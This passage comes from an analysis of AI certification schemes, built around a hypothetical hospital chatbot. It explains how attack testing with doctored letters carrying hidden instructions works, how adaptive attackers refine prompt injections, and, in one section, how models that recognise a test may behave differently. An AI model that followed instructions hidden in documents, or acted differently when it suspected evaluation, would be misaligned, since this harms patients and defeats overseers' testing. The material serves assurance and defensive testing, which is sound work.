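A draft HITRUST requirement on training data works in much the same way. An organisation that produces its own models has to evaluate, at least twice a year, whether it needs extra measures against poisoned data and against inputs designed to fool the model, and implement any it finds necessary. The assessor examines the policies, the procedures and the written evaluation. An organisation that sincerely but wrongly concluded that it needed no extra measures would pass without anyone having attacked its model to check that conclusion.

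One advantage of this approach over AIUC's is that the supplier can choose a tester who knows hospital software and let that person spend weeks on the attack that matters most. A hospital might learn more from the resulting report than from a certificate based on thousands of general scenarios. However, the hospital has to request the report and be able to tell a serious test from a superficial one.

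In January 2026, Wired-Gov described TS 104 216, ETSI's guide for assessors, as unfinished. It isn't clear whether ETSI has published it since then, or whether it will include any attack tests. If a supplier claims to have passed an assessment under TS 104 216, the hospital should ask which version the assessor used.

The ETSI standard only recommends independent security testers, and a conformity assessment can't reasonably demand more than the standard does. Assessments will most likely be closer to HITRUST's approach, in which an assessor checks that the supplier tested its system and reads the results.

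### What 1,000 failed attacks prove

Suppose the testers send the chatbot 1,000 doctored letters and none of them works. The formula for sampling approval records applies here too, with *p* now standing for the chance that a single attack succeeds:

(1 − *p*)^1000 = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000), or about 0.3%

If 1,000 attack attempts all fail, we can say with 95% confidence that the success rate *p* is at most about 0.3% per attempt. (This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of failed attempts.) But if *p* is 0.3% and an attacker also tries 1,000 times, the chance that every attempt fails is (1 − *p*)^1000, or about 5%, so the attacker has about a 95% chance of getting through at least once.

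The two figures match because they come from the same equation. At this level of confidence, a clean test can never rule out that the system would almost certainly fall to an attacker who made as many attempts as the testers did. The true attack success rate could be far lower, or zero, but the test can't distinguish these cases.

More attempts help, though slowly. The last two columns of this table assume that the true rate is as high as the clean test allows:

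| Test attempts, all unsuccessful | Highest rate the test allows | Chance that 100 attacks succeed at least once | Chance that 1,000 attacks do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% | 95% |
| 5,835 | 0.05% | 5% | 40% |
| 58,400 | 0.005% | 0.5% | 5% |

The third row uses the total number of tests run on ElevenLabs' agents, which overstates the evidence for any one risk. The tests covered 14 categories of risk, and a test for invented facts is not evidence about prompt injection. If the tests were spread evenly, each category would have about 417, and 417 attempts without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of 0.7%.

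Similar tests also provide less evidence than varied ones. Mindgard explains that the advertised figure of more than 5,000 scenarios refers to coverage across types of attack, with many versions of a single technique. If the 1,000 doctored letters consisted of 50 techniques in 20 wordings each, and the wordings of a technique nearly always succeeded or failed together, the testers would have the equivalent of about 50 independent tests rather than 1,000. The upper bound would then rise from 0.3% to nearly 6%.

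Dattani argues for running the same letter repeatedly because a language model's behaviour varies between runs, and he is right that a single run can mislead. But even a thousand runs measure only the risk from that letter.

For comparison, *Security challenges in AI agent deployment*, by Zou, Lin and colleagues, reports on a public competition to attack 22 AI agents. More than 60,000 of the 1.8 million prompt injection attempts succeeded, or about 3.3%. At that rate, 100 attempts would have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. The agents date from 2025, and the average hides differences between agents and between attackers, so this isn't an estimate for the hospital chatbot. It does suggest that an attack success rate of a few per cent, which might look fine in a test report, gives very little protection against a persistent attacker.

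### Attackers don't pick at random

Even these figures overstate the system's security, because they are based on the assumption that the attacker's attempts are random draws from the same pool as the testers', and an attacker has no reason to choose at random.

Suppose ten of 10,000 possible wordings of the hidden instruction work. Testers who try 1,000 different wordings at random have about a 35% chance of missing all ten and giving the chatbot a perfect result. An attacker can do better than random guessing, because the chatbot's answer to a failed wording may contain clues about why it failed, which the attacker can use to choose the next one.

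If the supplier rents a language model that anyone can rent, an attacker might rent the same model and practise the attack on it before posting a single letter to the hospital. Limiting the number of queries to the chatbot wouldn't stop this, and the hospital's logs wouldn't show the failed attempts.

Defences that did well against fixed sets of attacks have done much worse against attackers who adapt. *Adaptive Adversaries*, a 2026 benchmark, found the same pattern. In certification, a low attack success rate on a fixed set of scenarios is therefore best read as a minimum estimate of the system's vulnerability, which could be much higher.

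Testers can narrow the gap by adapting as attackers do. AIUC's requirement on attacks lists red teaming among the suitable methods, and a skilled person who can change approach after each failure imitates an attacker better than a script does. A report that "two specialists worked for ten days and got through on the eighth" is then more useful to a hospital than a percentage, because it gives a rough idea of the effort an attack would take. The result still depends on how skilled the specialists were, and a supplier that wanted a good result could hire weak ones.

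### When the model recognises a test

Another problem, which has become more pressing in 2026, is that evaluators of recent models often find remarks in a model's reasoning that it may be in a test. If the model then behaves differently, the results don't show the hospital how it will behave in use.

A letter written by a tester may well look staged, for example because the patient has an odd name and no medical history, and the second paragraph contains an instruction to reveal secrets. A model might refuse the instruction because the letter looks staged, then follow a similar one in a letter that looks real. It could also follow a harmful instruction in a test because the patients are plainly invented, when it would refuse the same instruction in a real letter. Testers can't correct either error by running more tests, because even a hundred thousand staged letters would only give a very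 precise estimate of how the chatbot handles staged letters.

Some of the test evidence still holds. A simple filter that looks for hidden text works the same way in a test as on a ward, and so does a database rule that limits which letters the chatbot may open. Anything that depends on the language model's behaviour, including a filter that is itself a language model, may work differently on the ward.

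Testers can reduce the problem by making the tests more realistic. They could base the letters on the hospital's own templates, mix a few doctored ones into a large number of ordinary ones, and send them by the usual route. Where the provider lets them see the model's reasoning, they could also report how often that reasoning mentioned a test, and give the success rates with and without those cases. The comparison wouldn't be conclusive, because a model can react to a suspicion that doesn't appear in its reasoning. But if the rates differed a lot, the hospital would at least know to distrust the more favourable one.

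### The case for testing anyway

The schemes' defenders can accept most of this criticism and still reply, with good reason, that testing is meant to catch known weaknesses, and to catch them again when they come back. Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, published by a company that sells a customer service agent, presents the certificate as evidence that somebody tested the controls, not as a general guarantee. Moras stresses that the tests recur and that AIUC updates the standard every quarter.

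Attack tests are poor at proving that a system is very secure, but very good at exposing one that isn't. If the letter filter misses one doctored letter in ten, a test with 50 varied letters has a more than 99% chance of revealing at least one miss. An assessor who relied on the supplier's policy, settings and log might have found them all in order and passed the filter.

Repeated tests are also the best available way to notice a regression, where a defence that used to work stops working. Suppose the model provider releases an update in August, and a type of letter that the chatbot resisted in June now works one time in twenty. The supplier's paperwork would not reveal the change, because its policy is the same and its filter is still on, but a test with 100 letters of that type would have an over 99% chance of exposing it. Fixed scenarios are useful here because testers can compare September's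 results directly with June's, although they are a weak guide to what a determined attacker could do.

Known attacks are worth stopping because many attackers copy methods that worked elsewhere instead of inventing their own. A chatbot that is still vulnerable to last year's attacks is less secure than one vulnerable only to new ones. A hospital choosing between a supplier with recent test results and one with only a policy should normally prefer the first.

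Using the same tests for many suppliers has a drawback. If AIUC's scenarios all miss some type of letter, every certified chatbot could have the same weakness, and the hospitals that bought them would all feel equally safe. AIUC itself warns that reliance on a few testing methods can become a source of "correlated false confidence". A hospital with the means could commission a small test of its own, with scenarios that AIUC didn't write.

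No realistic number of tests can bring the upper bound down to zero, so the supplier should also plan for a letter whose attack succeeds. In its statement of applicability, the supplier said that the chatbot can search only the letters of the patient whose record is open. If the database enforces this limit, a successful attack can't reach other patients' letters, whatever its wording. An assessor can test the limit much as they would test a password rule, by requesting another patient's letter through each route the chatbot has to the database and confirming that the database refuses the request.

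## Keeping a certificate valid when the AI system changes

An assessor examines the chatbot over a few weeks or months, but a hospital may rely on the resulting certificate for up to three years. That works well enough for door locks and backups, which change slowly, but the chatbot could be running on a different language model within months.

### How long certificates last

ISO certificates last the longest, at three years under ISO/IEC 17021-1. The certification body carries out a surveillance audit, a shorter audit of part of the management system, at least once a year. It audits the whole system again before the certificate expires.

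| Certificate | Valid for | Scheduled checks in between |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27001 or ISO/IEC 42001 | Three years | A surveillance audit at least once a year |
| HITRUST AI certificate with an e1 or i1 | One year | None |
| HITRUST AI certificate with an r2 | Two years | An interim assessment by the first anniversary, with a sample of the AI requirements |
| AIUC-1 | Twelve months | Attack tests at least every three months |

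Only AIUC-1 schedules attacks on the product by outside testers between audits. But, as *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* points out, the certificate reflects only the annual audit, so the hospital should also ask for the latest quarterly test results.

A certificate can also end early. HITRUST (2023) set out the conditions in a letter certifying the cloud services of Softlayer, an IBM company. The letter lists 43 data centres by name and gives the certificate two years, assuming that:

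- no data breach that the law requires Softlayer to report to a federal or state agency has affected the assessed environment
- no significant change has occurred in policies, practices, controls or processes that might affect Softlayer's ability to meet the criteria
- Softlayer completes the interim assessment on time.

If any of these fails, HITRUST investigates and may revoke the certificate.

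The breach condition is narrower than it looks. Read literally, it wouldn't cover a leak at a British hospital that the supplier had to report only to a British regulator. The condition on changes has the opposite problem, because the letter doesn't define "significant". A language model isn't a policy, practice, control or process, although a new one can weaken several controls at once. The supplier would have to decide whether a new model counts, and it has an obvious reason to decide that it doesn't. (Softlayer's letter concerns ordinary cloud infrastructure, so an AI supplier should check the wording of its own.)

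### The parts that keep changing

A supplier that rents a model requests it by name through the provider's interface. Some names refer to one fixed version and others to whichever version is newest. If the name refers to the newest version, the provider can replace the model without any change to the supplier's code. A fixed version is much better for anyone relying on a certificate, but it only delays the change, because providers eventually retire old versions.

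The supplier also makes its own changes. The system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every question, might include a sentence telling the model to ignore commands in letters. An engineer who shortens the prompt to save money could delete that sentence. Adding a tool, such as one for booking appointments, gives a successful attacker another way to misuse the system. HITRUST has separate change control requirements for models and for the tools a language model can use, which seems sensible, since a different team may look after each.

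The search index, the searchable copy of the letters, also changes after the assessment. If 500 letters arrive every day, then four months later the index holds about 60,000 that the assessor could not have seen. A scan of the index on the day of the assessment therefore soon becomes poor evidence. The assessor needs evidence that the supplier checks every letter on arrival.

HITRUST acknowledges that AI systems may need more frequent maintenance than other software because data, models and threats drift, but it doesn't shorten the AI certificate's validity period to match.

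### An upgrade in the fourth month

Suppose the supplier obtains its certificates on 1 January. In April, the model provider retires the version that the assessors examined, and the supplier switches to its successor without changing anything else.

| Control | Evidence from the assessment | After the upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| Policies, staff training, data centre security | Documents, interviews, inspections | Survives |
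| The database releases only the open patient's letters | Refused requests for other letters | Survives, because the database refuses whatever the model asks for |
| Query limits | A setting and a test | Survives if the supplier's own software enforces them |
| Logging | Entries with all six required items | Mostly survives; new entries must show the new version |
| Input filter | A setting and test results | Survives if the filter is separate software; void if it relies on the old model |
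| Output filter | Tests on the old model's answers | Doubtful, because the new model may word or format a leak differently |
| Resistance to doctored letters | Attack test results | Void |
| Review of the model card | Notes on the old model's card | Void |
| Inventory of AI systems | An entry with the old version | Out of date until the supplier corrects it |
| Threat register | Threats identified before launch | Incomplete; HITRUST requires a new round before the new model goes into use |
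| Monthly check for suspicious changes | Comparison with approved settings | Needs a new baseline, or every later check will flag the upgrade |
| Restricted access to the model (inherited) | The provider's own assessment | Survives only if that assessment covers the platform running the new model |

Most of the rows remain at least partly valid. But the supplier loses its evidence about what the chatbot does when it reads a doctored letter, which is what the hospital was most worried about.

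The old attack results are still useful as a baseline for the new model. A newer model often does better overall, but it can do worse on a particular type of letter, and an average would not show that.

A better model can also create a new route for attack. For example, the old model might read only typed text, while the new one also reads scanned images. An attacker could then hide an instruction in a scan. There was no reason to list this attack in the threat register in January, and a filter that checks only typed text would miss it. Rerunning January's tests wouldn't reveal the problem, because the letters used in them contain no scans.

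### Reporting the upgrade

Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, a certified company must tell its certification body without delay about anything that may affect whether its management system still meets the standard, such as major changes to that system and its processes. This requirement arguably doesn't cover a new model version. Both ISO management standards do require the supplier to reassess its risks when significant changes are proposed or occur, and the auditor can ask to see that assessment. But the first surveillance audit might not happen until the following January, nine months after the upgrade.

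With a HITRUST e1, the next scheduled outside review is the assessment for the following year's certificate, when the assessor can check whether the supplier updated its threat register before the upgrade. AIUC-1 requires the supplier to run its own tests before releasing a significant change, and outside checks happen more often because AIUC's testers return every three months. If they last came at the end of March, though, the new model could be in use until the end of June before an outsider attacks it.

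FedRAMP, the US government's programme for certifying the cloud services that federal agencies use, has much more explicit rules. They would matter to the supplier if it wanted to sell to the hospitals that the government runs for veterans. Under FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026), a supplier must classify each significant change and keep a record of how it did so:

- A routine recurring change, such as an ordinary software patch, needs no notice.
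- An adaptive change needs a notice within 10 business days after the supplier finishes it. One of FedRAMP's examples is adding models to an approved AI service without exposing customers' data to new services.
- A transformative change needs notice of the initial plan at least 30 business days before it starts and of the final plan at least 10 before. Further notices follow when the supplier finishes the change and when it has verified the result. Examples include an AI capability that sends customers' data to a new outside company or trains a model on the data.
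- A change of certification class needs a new assessment.

The chatbot's upgrade would probably count as adaptive, because the letters still go to the same provider. Moving to another company's model would probably be transformative. FedRAMP (2026) defines an adaptive change as one that doesn't introduce substantial new security risks needing in-depth assessment, but it is doubtful that a new language model meets that definition. The examples classify changes by where the data goes, and a doctored letter may work on the new model even if the data goes to the same place.

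FedRAMP used to require approval in advance, and a few overburdened agency security teams held up changes across the government (FedRAMP, 2025). Waiting for approval can also be dangerous if the new model fixes a weakness in the old one. But if notice comes only after the change, nurses could use the new model for two weeks before the hospital hears about it. A hospital can require by contract that it receive notice before any change of model, along with the results of new attack tests on the new version.

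The supplier shouldn't need a complete reassessment each time. FedRAMP (2026) lets an applicant update an initial assessment that is up to nine months old by having a recognised assessor review only what has changed since. A similar review would suit the chatbot, with the assessor focusing on the void and doubtful rows of the table.

### Evidence that software can read

Before an assessor can review the changes, someone has to work out which evidence depended on the old model. That is tedious if the evidence consists of reports, spreadsheets and screenshots. One proposal is to record controls and results in a standard format, so that software can find those affected and rerun the tests.

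NIST already has such a format for ordinary security, called OSCAL (Open Security Controls Assessment Language). Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable*, propose extending it to AI. They describe six kinds of OSCAL document. Besides a catalogue and a profile, these are:

- a component definition, which describes how a product or tool implements them
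- an assessment plan, which sets out what to test, when and against which criteria
- assessment results
- a plan of action and milestones, which tracks the repair of failed controls.

OSCAL also has a format for system security plans, which their list omits. This format is the closest to a statement of applicability because it describes how a particular system meets each control.

The proposal adds 16 properties that can be attached to a control. Six describe the test's metric, comparison, threshold, severity, method and target (a system, dataset or model). Three specify the phase of the system's life in which the test runs, the period over which it runs, and whether a failure stops the process, raises a warning or is only logged. Four link the control to a risk, a treatment, a policy and an objective. The last three record why the threshold is defensible, how much remaining risk is acceptable,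 and whom the organisation consulted.

The paper includes a worked entry for a credit-scoring model. The entry's metric is disparate impact, the rate of favourable outcomes in one group divided by the rate in another. The right-hand column shows a possible equivalent for the chatbot.

| Property | Credit-scoring entry | Possible chatbot entry |
|---|---|---|
| Metric | Disparate impact by gender | Share of doctored letters that succeed |
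| Threshold | At least 0.8 | At most 0.01 |
| Reason for the threshold | "EEOC Four-Fifths Rule (1978)" | No accepted rule to cite |
| Acceptable remaining risk | At least 0.80 after mitigation | To be agreed with the hospital |
| Severity | High | High |
| Life-cycle phase | Training | Validation and monitoring |
| If the test fails | Stop the training | Don't release the new model |
| Linked risk and treatment | R-042 and T-017 | Hidden instructions; input filter |

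The reason for the threshold is probably the most useful addition, because it lets readers challenge the number. The four-fifths rule comes from American guidelines on hiring, so a reader could ask whether it suits loans. There is no similar rule to borrow for doctored letters, so a supplier that chose 1% would have to justify that figure on its own. To support it at 95% confidence, the supplier would need to test 299 doctored letters without any of them succeeding.

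Cilla Ugarte and colleagues tested the approach on two systems. The first was a simple credit-scoring model built from 1,000 records and tested against five controls. It passed four, but scored 0.286 on the fifth, disparate impact by age, against a threshold of 0.50, and the software automatically opened a repair item. The researchers then reweighted the data to reduce the difference between men and women, which left the age problem unsolved. The second system used a ready-made model that outlines 105 anatomical structures in CT scans, and the software produced 37 results across different groups of patients.

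These tests show that the software runs and produces output in the right format, but the results can still be wrong. The paper gives the gender ratio in the credit data as 0.818, just above the threshold of 0.80. Yet the rates it reports for women and men, 35.16% and 27.68%, give a ratio of 0.787, just below the threshold, and NIST's format checker cannot detect the discrepancy.

Neither system contained a language model, and the software covers only the period before a product goes on sale. The properties for monitoring exist, but the monitoring software that would use them is still hypothetical. The first author founded the company that makes the software. For the chatbot, this is therefore a promising but not yet tested way to organise evidence. The supplier would also need to record the model version with every result, so that old results could be marked out of date when the version changes.

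### Continuous monitoring in FedRAMP 20x

Continuous monitoring goes further, using software to check controls every few days instead of waiting for the next audit. The largest trial is FedRAMP 20x, a new route to FedRAMP certification that began with a pilot in 2025.

A supplier on this route has to achieve the outcomes listed in FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026), such as logging and monitoring changes to the service, restricting each user to what they need, and reviewing the configuration for drift, meaning unplanned departures from the approved settings. Certificates come in four classes, A to D, with rules getting stricter towards D. For Class C, the supplier needs at least two automated ways of checking each indicator, and has to supply six months of past results once it has been running that long.

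FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) requires checks of software and equipment at least every three days in Class C and every seven days in Class B. Anything that a machine can't check needs a check every three months. FedRAMP also treats an out-of-date description of a control as a vulnerability that the supplier must fix. If the chatbot supplier's records still named the old model in May, that alone would count as a vulnerability. Under FedRAMP's *20x Class A Related Rules* (2026), the supplier sends its customers a report every three months on what has changed and what it plans to change.

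The trial is still at an early stage. FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap* records 26 complete applications to the first pilot, and the programme reviewed 13 of them during that phase. The full rules came out in June 2026. Fitzgerald (2026), in *FedRAMP 20x*, reports that the first full Class C certificate went to Perplexity's enterprise and API platform on 29 October. In early November, FedRAMP listed 557 certified services, 37 of them under 20x. Class D is still at the pilot stage.

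AI companies are well represented among the early participants. OpenAI (2026) announced in April that ChatGPT Enterprise and its API platform had received a 20x authorisation at the Moderate level, an older class name. A supplier that rents its model from a company on this route could at least expect to hear regularly about changes to the provider's platform.

Most cloud companies will have to move to FedRAMP's newer certification route. According to FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026*, the programme will stop accepting new certifications on the older route, Rev5, on 11 June 2027. Existing Rev5 certifications will remain active until at least the end of 2028.

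Cilla Ugarte and colleagues cite FedRAMP as a precedent for OSCAL and say that the programme mandates it for all authorisations. It no longer does. The 2026 rules require files in JSON, a common format for structured data, that follow FedRAMP's own simpler templates, and OSCAL is an option in some cases. FedRAMP, the largest trial of machine-readable evidence, therefore supports automation in general more strongly than it supports OSCAL.

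### A correct setting may not be enough

Automated checks are very good at detecting changes. If an engineer switches off the letter filter on a Tuesday, a check run every three days will detect it by Friday, whereas an annual audit might miss it. But if the filter stays on all year, the supplier will collect about 120 results showing this, and the last will be no better evidence than the first that the filter stops doctored letters.

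FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) requires evidence both that a safeguard is in place and that it works. In its example, the supplier first confirms that the firewall rules exist, then measures whether the firewall blocks traffic. Software can run both checks on a firewall because the rules define which traffic to block. But software that only monitors ordinary use can't measure whether the letter filter works, because the log doesn't record which doctored letters the filter missed.

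The supplier can partly get around this by sending known doctored letters through a test copy of the chatbot every night. If the provider replaced the model without warning and a known attack began to work again, the supplier could find out by the next morning instead of waiting up to three months for AIUC's testers. FedRAMP's indicators don't require such a test, because they cover the security of cloud services in general, not how a language model responds to the text it is given.

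A nightly test covers only the attacks someone has included in it. FedRAMP keeps a yearly independent assessment alongside the automated checks, and tells assessors to examine the safeguards themselves instead of relying on documents or screenshots. In the chatbot's case, a good assessor might notice that the new model can read scanned images and ask why the nightly test includes no scanned letters.

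## Who checks the assessors

Whether an assessor asks about scanned letters depends on how much they know about language models and how many days the fee covers. The hospital can't judge either of these, because it never meets the assessor and a careless audit can produce the same one-page certificate as a careful one. Somebody else has to check the assessors, and the schemes differ a lot in who does this and how often.

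### Accreditation and ISO/IEC 42006

For an accredited ISO certificate, the supplier hires a certification body, and an accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain, checks the certification body against ISO/IEC 17021-1. The accreditation body reads files from finished audits and sends staff to watch auditors at work on a client's premises. It repeats these checks regularly and can suspend or withdraw the accreditation. Accreditation bodies also evaluate one another across borders, so a hospital in Leeds can rely on a certificate issued in Rotterdam.

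Much of ISO/IEC 17021-1 concerns independence. A certification body may not sell advice on management systems, because it would then be auditing its own advice. The people who did an audit can't also decide whether to grant the certificate. The certification body also may not suggest that certification will be easier, faster or cheaper for a supplier that uses a particular consultancy.

These rules apply to management systems of every kind, so they can't go into much detail about AI. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds that detail for bodies that certify against ISO/IEC 42001. It requires audit teams to understand AI as well as auditing, including how organisations develop and use AI systems and what harm those systems can do to people. One person needn't know all of this, since the certification body can put together a team or bring in a technical expert.

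ISO/IEC 17021-1 largely leaves each certification body to work out its own method for setting audit time. ISO/IEC 42006 narrows that freedom by basing the number of days broadly on how many people work within the scope, with adjustments for matters such as the complexity of the AI systems. This matters because cheaper audits save money by taking fewer days. If one certification body quotes eight days and another three, the supplier has an obvious reason to choose the second. A common method limits how far apart the quotes can be.

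An auditor who meets these requirements still may not know how to attack a chatbot, because the auditor's job is to audit a management system. Accreditation is also usually voluntary, and an unaccredited firm can issue an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate that looks much like an accredited one. The hospital should therefore look for the accreditation body's mark and check that the accreditation covers ISO/IEC 42001. The Cloud Security Alliance treats STAR for AI certification as an extension to the scope of an ISO management system, so the hospital could also ask whether the accreditation body looks at that extension.

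Certification bodies pay the accreditation bodies that supervise them, so the conflict of interest recurs one level up. It is probably milder there because Britain and each EU country have a single national accreditation body, which makes it hard to shop around for a lenient one, although the United States has several.

### Accountants, HITRUST and AIUC

Licensed accounting firms issue SOC 2 reports, and the profession supervises itself. Its rules require the accountant to be independent of the client in fact and in appearance. According to the AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025), another accounting firm reviews each enrolled firm's work every three years. The compliance vendor Secureframe lists the possible ratings as pass, pass with deficiencies, and fail.

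A CPA firm can issue a SOC 2 report without approval from anyone outside the firm. Pearlman's *The Gap in AICPA Peer Review for New CPA Firms* explains that a new firm's first peer review is ordinarily due 18 months after it enrols. A firm that opened and enrolled in January 2026 and signed 20 reports a month could therefore issue 360 before its review was due in July 2027, while truthfully telling customers that it was enrolled in peer review. Pearlman adds that the same people can move to a new firm, which also has no review on record.

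HITRUST keeps more control over certification. The supplier chooses and pays an external assessor from HITRUST's approved list, but the assessor can't issue the certificate. HITRUST's own staff first review the submitted work, including the evidence for a sample of the scores, so an assessor who passes everybody would have to get past the same reviewers repeatedly. But HITRUST also earns money from assessments, and no outside body accredits it as UKAS accredits the bodies that issue ISO certificates.

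AIUC's arrangement is the most concentrated, since the company writes the standard, runs the attack tests and has a business interest in insuring AI agents.

On an unfriendly reading, AIUC has a conflict of interest at every step. It earns more if more companies pass, and it can change the standard, the tests or the pass mark if too few do. Outside audit firms examine the controls, but they need AIUC's approval. BSI's accreditations for ISO/IEC 42001 don't cover audits against AIUC's standard.

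On a charitable reading, insurance gives AIUC a reason to be strict that an ordinary assessor lacks. An insurer has to pay for a leak from a chatbot it wrongly passed, whereas an auditor would still keep the fee.

Liability for claims gives a tester more reason to fail a weak chatbot when the potential claims are large relative to the fee. Suppose a tester earns $50,000 for certifying a chatbot and is liable for up to $1 million in claims. If the chatbot is weak, the chance of a full claim that year might be 4% instead of 1%, which costs the tester an extra $30,000 on average. The tester would still make money by passing it. If the tester were liable for $5 million, the extra cost would be $150,000, and the tester would be better off financially failing the chatbot.

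The favourable interpretation also requires AIUC to bear a good part of the losses. If outside insurers pay the claims and AIUC earns a commission, it loses some goodwill and perhaps a future contract when its verdict is wrong. A leak that never leads to a claim costs an insurer nothing, however bad it is for the patients. AIUC could strengthen its case considerably by publishing how much of each loss it bears.

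### The supplier pays and the hospital relies

All four arrangements have to deal with the same problem. The supplier chooses and pays the assessor, while the hospital relies on the result. The compliance website ComplianceHub calls this a structural problem, because the buyer of a report isn't always the one who suffers if it is wrong.

A supplier that only wants to win a tender has little reason to pay for a strict assessor when a lax one provides the same certificate. An assessor who fails clients may lose them to one who passes them. Standards can fall this way without anyone being dishonest, because an assessor under pressure on price can ask fewer questions. The risk to its reputation gives an old, well-known firm a reason to stay strict, but a new firm has much less to lose.

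A large company can also employ auditors who report to its board instead of to the managers they audit. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) consider this for the developers of the most capable models in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*. An in-house team makes it easier to protect company secrets, but its independence is easier to doubt than an outside firm's. Internal audit might help at the company whose model the chatbot supplier rents, but a supplier with ten employees is very unlikely to set up an audit department.

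### The Delve affair

Delve, an American start-up, sells software that helps companies prepare for SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001. It had reached a valuation of $300 million, according to MIT's student newspaper, The Tech (*Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud*, 2026). In late December 2025, an anonymous e-mail told hundreds of its clients that their audit reports were fraudulent and that a spreadsheet with links to the reports had been open to the public. On 18 March 2026, an anonymous account called DeepDelver published a long analysis of the leaked files (Sherry, *The Delve Scandal*).

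In *Delve*, DeepDelver (2026) claims to work for a former client of the company. The leak contained 494 SOC 2 reports, 259 of them Type 2, and DeepDelver searched them for identical sentences. One sentence about security software on staff computers appeared in 493 of the 494, and another, with a grammatical mistake, appeared in 492.

Some of the drafts already contained the auditor's tests, results and final verdict, although the clients hadn't yet supplied a description of their company, a network diagram or a signature. Others seem to have been trial runs, with random letters such as "sdf" in place of the company's name. One draft had the cover of one audit firm and the licence number of another.

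DeepDelver also alleges that Delve supplied invented evidence. Delve's software offered ready-made board minutes, a list of ten risks and three security incidents, which a client could accept with a click. According to DeepDelver, Delve marked training and background checks as complete for employees who had done neither.

In all 259 Type 2 reports, the auditor said it couldn't test the response to security incidents "because there no security incidents", with the same word missing each time. The auditor also said in every report that no customer had left during the period, so it couldn't test whether the company deleted departing customers' data. If each company had a 95% chance of losing no customer in three months, the chance that all 259 kept every customer would be 0.95^259, or about one in 600,000. If each company's chance were 99%, it would still be only about 7%.

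Delve denies the accusations. In its *Response to Misleading Claims*, the company says that it doesn't issue reports, that independent licensed auditors test the controls and form the opinions, and that its minutes and policies are templates for clients to edit. It considers overlapping text normal because many clients adopt the same set of controls.

That is a fair explanation for identical descriptions of controls, but a poor one for identical test results, particularly on whether customers had left. DeepDelver compared some of the leaked drafts with the published versions and reports finding no difference in the text apart from the auditor's signature. This weakens a possible reply from Delve, that the leaked files were only drafts that auditors were free to change.

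*Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, a second statement, followed about two weeks later. In it, Kaushik, who runs Delve, apologised to customers for the inconvenience and conceded that the company had fallen short of its own standard. Delve was removing some audit firms from its network, offering free repeat audits and "halting any automation that interacts with audit workflows". Kaushik also said the leak was the work of an attacker who had bought Delve's product under false pretences and stolen its data. By describing the spreadsheet as stolen, he confirmed that it was real. His account of the leak may be right, but how the files got out has little bearing on why they are so alike.

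None of this proves that any particular client was insecure. *Our response to the Delve compliance report* (2026), by Scape, one of the clients, says that the accusation concerns whether Delve verified Scape's controls, and that the controls exist either way. That may well be true, but Scape's customers would have wanted the report so that they didn't have to take the company's word for it.

The low price might have been a warning. DeepDelver's employer negotiated Delve's offer down from $15,000 to $6,000, including ISO/IEC 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test. DeepDelver also reports that people connected to the audit firms quoted less than $2,000 for a SOC 2 audit and an ISO/IEC 27001 audit together. At $100 an hour, that would pay for less than 20 hours of work across both audits.

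Supervisors had known about this type of risk for years. Guidance from MNCPA (2024), the accountants' society in Minnesota, refers to a December 2022 alert about auditors who rely too heavily on the output of SOC 2 software. In *An open letter to AICPA and ISO accreditation bodies* (2026), Probo complains that audit firms kept their licences despite repeated reports that their work was meaningless. Probo competes with Delve in selling compliance software, so it isn't neutral, but a leak and an anonymous blogger did bring the matter to light before any supervisor acted in public.

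The start-up investor Y Combinator has dropped Delve. The AICPA says it is looking into the allegations and will act against members who broke professional standards or weren't enrolled in peer review. In White and Beltran v. Mercor, a lawsuit in a federal court in Texas, the amended complaint of 5 April 2026 accuses Delve of fabricating at least 494 reports, according to a summary by ComplianceHub (2026). As of early December 2026, no court or professional body seems to have made a public finding on whether that is true.

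### The LiteLLM compromise

The same lawsuit names the maker of LiteLLM, an AI gateway that gives software developers a single interface to more than a hundred language models. A supplier like the one in the hospital example might well put it between its chatbot and the model it rents. LiteLLM's website advertised SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO/IEC 27001. According to TechInformed, TechCrunch reported that Delve had handled that certification work.

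On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. The added code collected passwords, cloud credentials and access keys and sent them to the attackers. In one version, it ran every time Python started, even for programs that didn't use LiteLLM. Someone noticed the attack because a bug in the malicious code crashed people's machines. PyPI quarantined both versions after about 40 minutes.

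Forty minutes was long enough to do damage. Trend Micro (2026), a security company, counted 3.4 million downloads of LiteLLM in one day, or about 95,000 every 40 minutes if spread evenly. Many of those would have been for older, clean versions, so the number of victims was presumably lower. One victim was Mercor, a recruitment company that supplies experts to AI developers, which described itself as one of thousands of companies affected.

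The attackers got in through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran as part of its release process. Somebody had compromised Trivy itself on 19 March. LiteLLM named three things that made the damage worse:

- It ran the scanner in an environment shared with other work.
- It stored permanent credentials for publishing releases where the scanner could read them.
- It hadn't fixed which version of Trivy to use, so it picked up the bad one automatically.

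Nobody outside the dispute can yet say whether LiteLLM's certificates were sound. A week after the attack, Dholakia announced in *LiteLLM + Vanta* that his company would seek both certificates again with a different software vendor and was looking for independent auditors. The plaintiffs in Texas treat this as an admission that the old certificates were worthless, but it could equally be what any company would do once customers had stopped trusting the name on its paperwork.

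Even a sound certificate might not have prevented the attack, but a good assessor could have objected to the permanent credentials, because both SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001 cover access control. Credentials that expire within minutes would have made the theft much harder to exploit. Under SOC 2's criterion on managing vendors, CC9.2, an assessor might also have asked how LiteLLM checked the tools it downloaded.

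But neither standard explicitly requires a company to fix the version of its security scanner, and an assessor working through a sample could easily have missed that the version wasn't fixed. Running a scanner at all normally counts in a company's favour. An assessor who visited in February would have seen a genuine copy of Trivy running and correctly marked the control as working. The attack on LiteLLM came only five days after the attack on Trivy, and an annual audit is very unlikely to fall in such a short gap.

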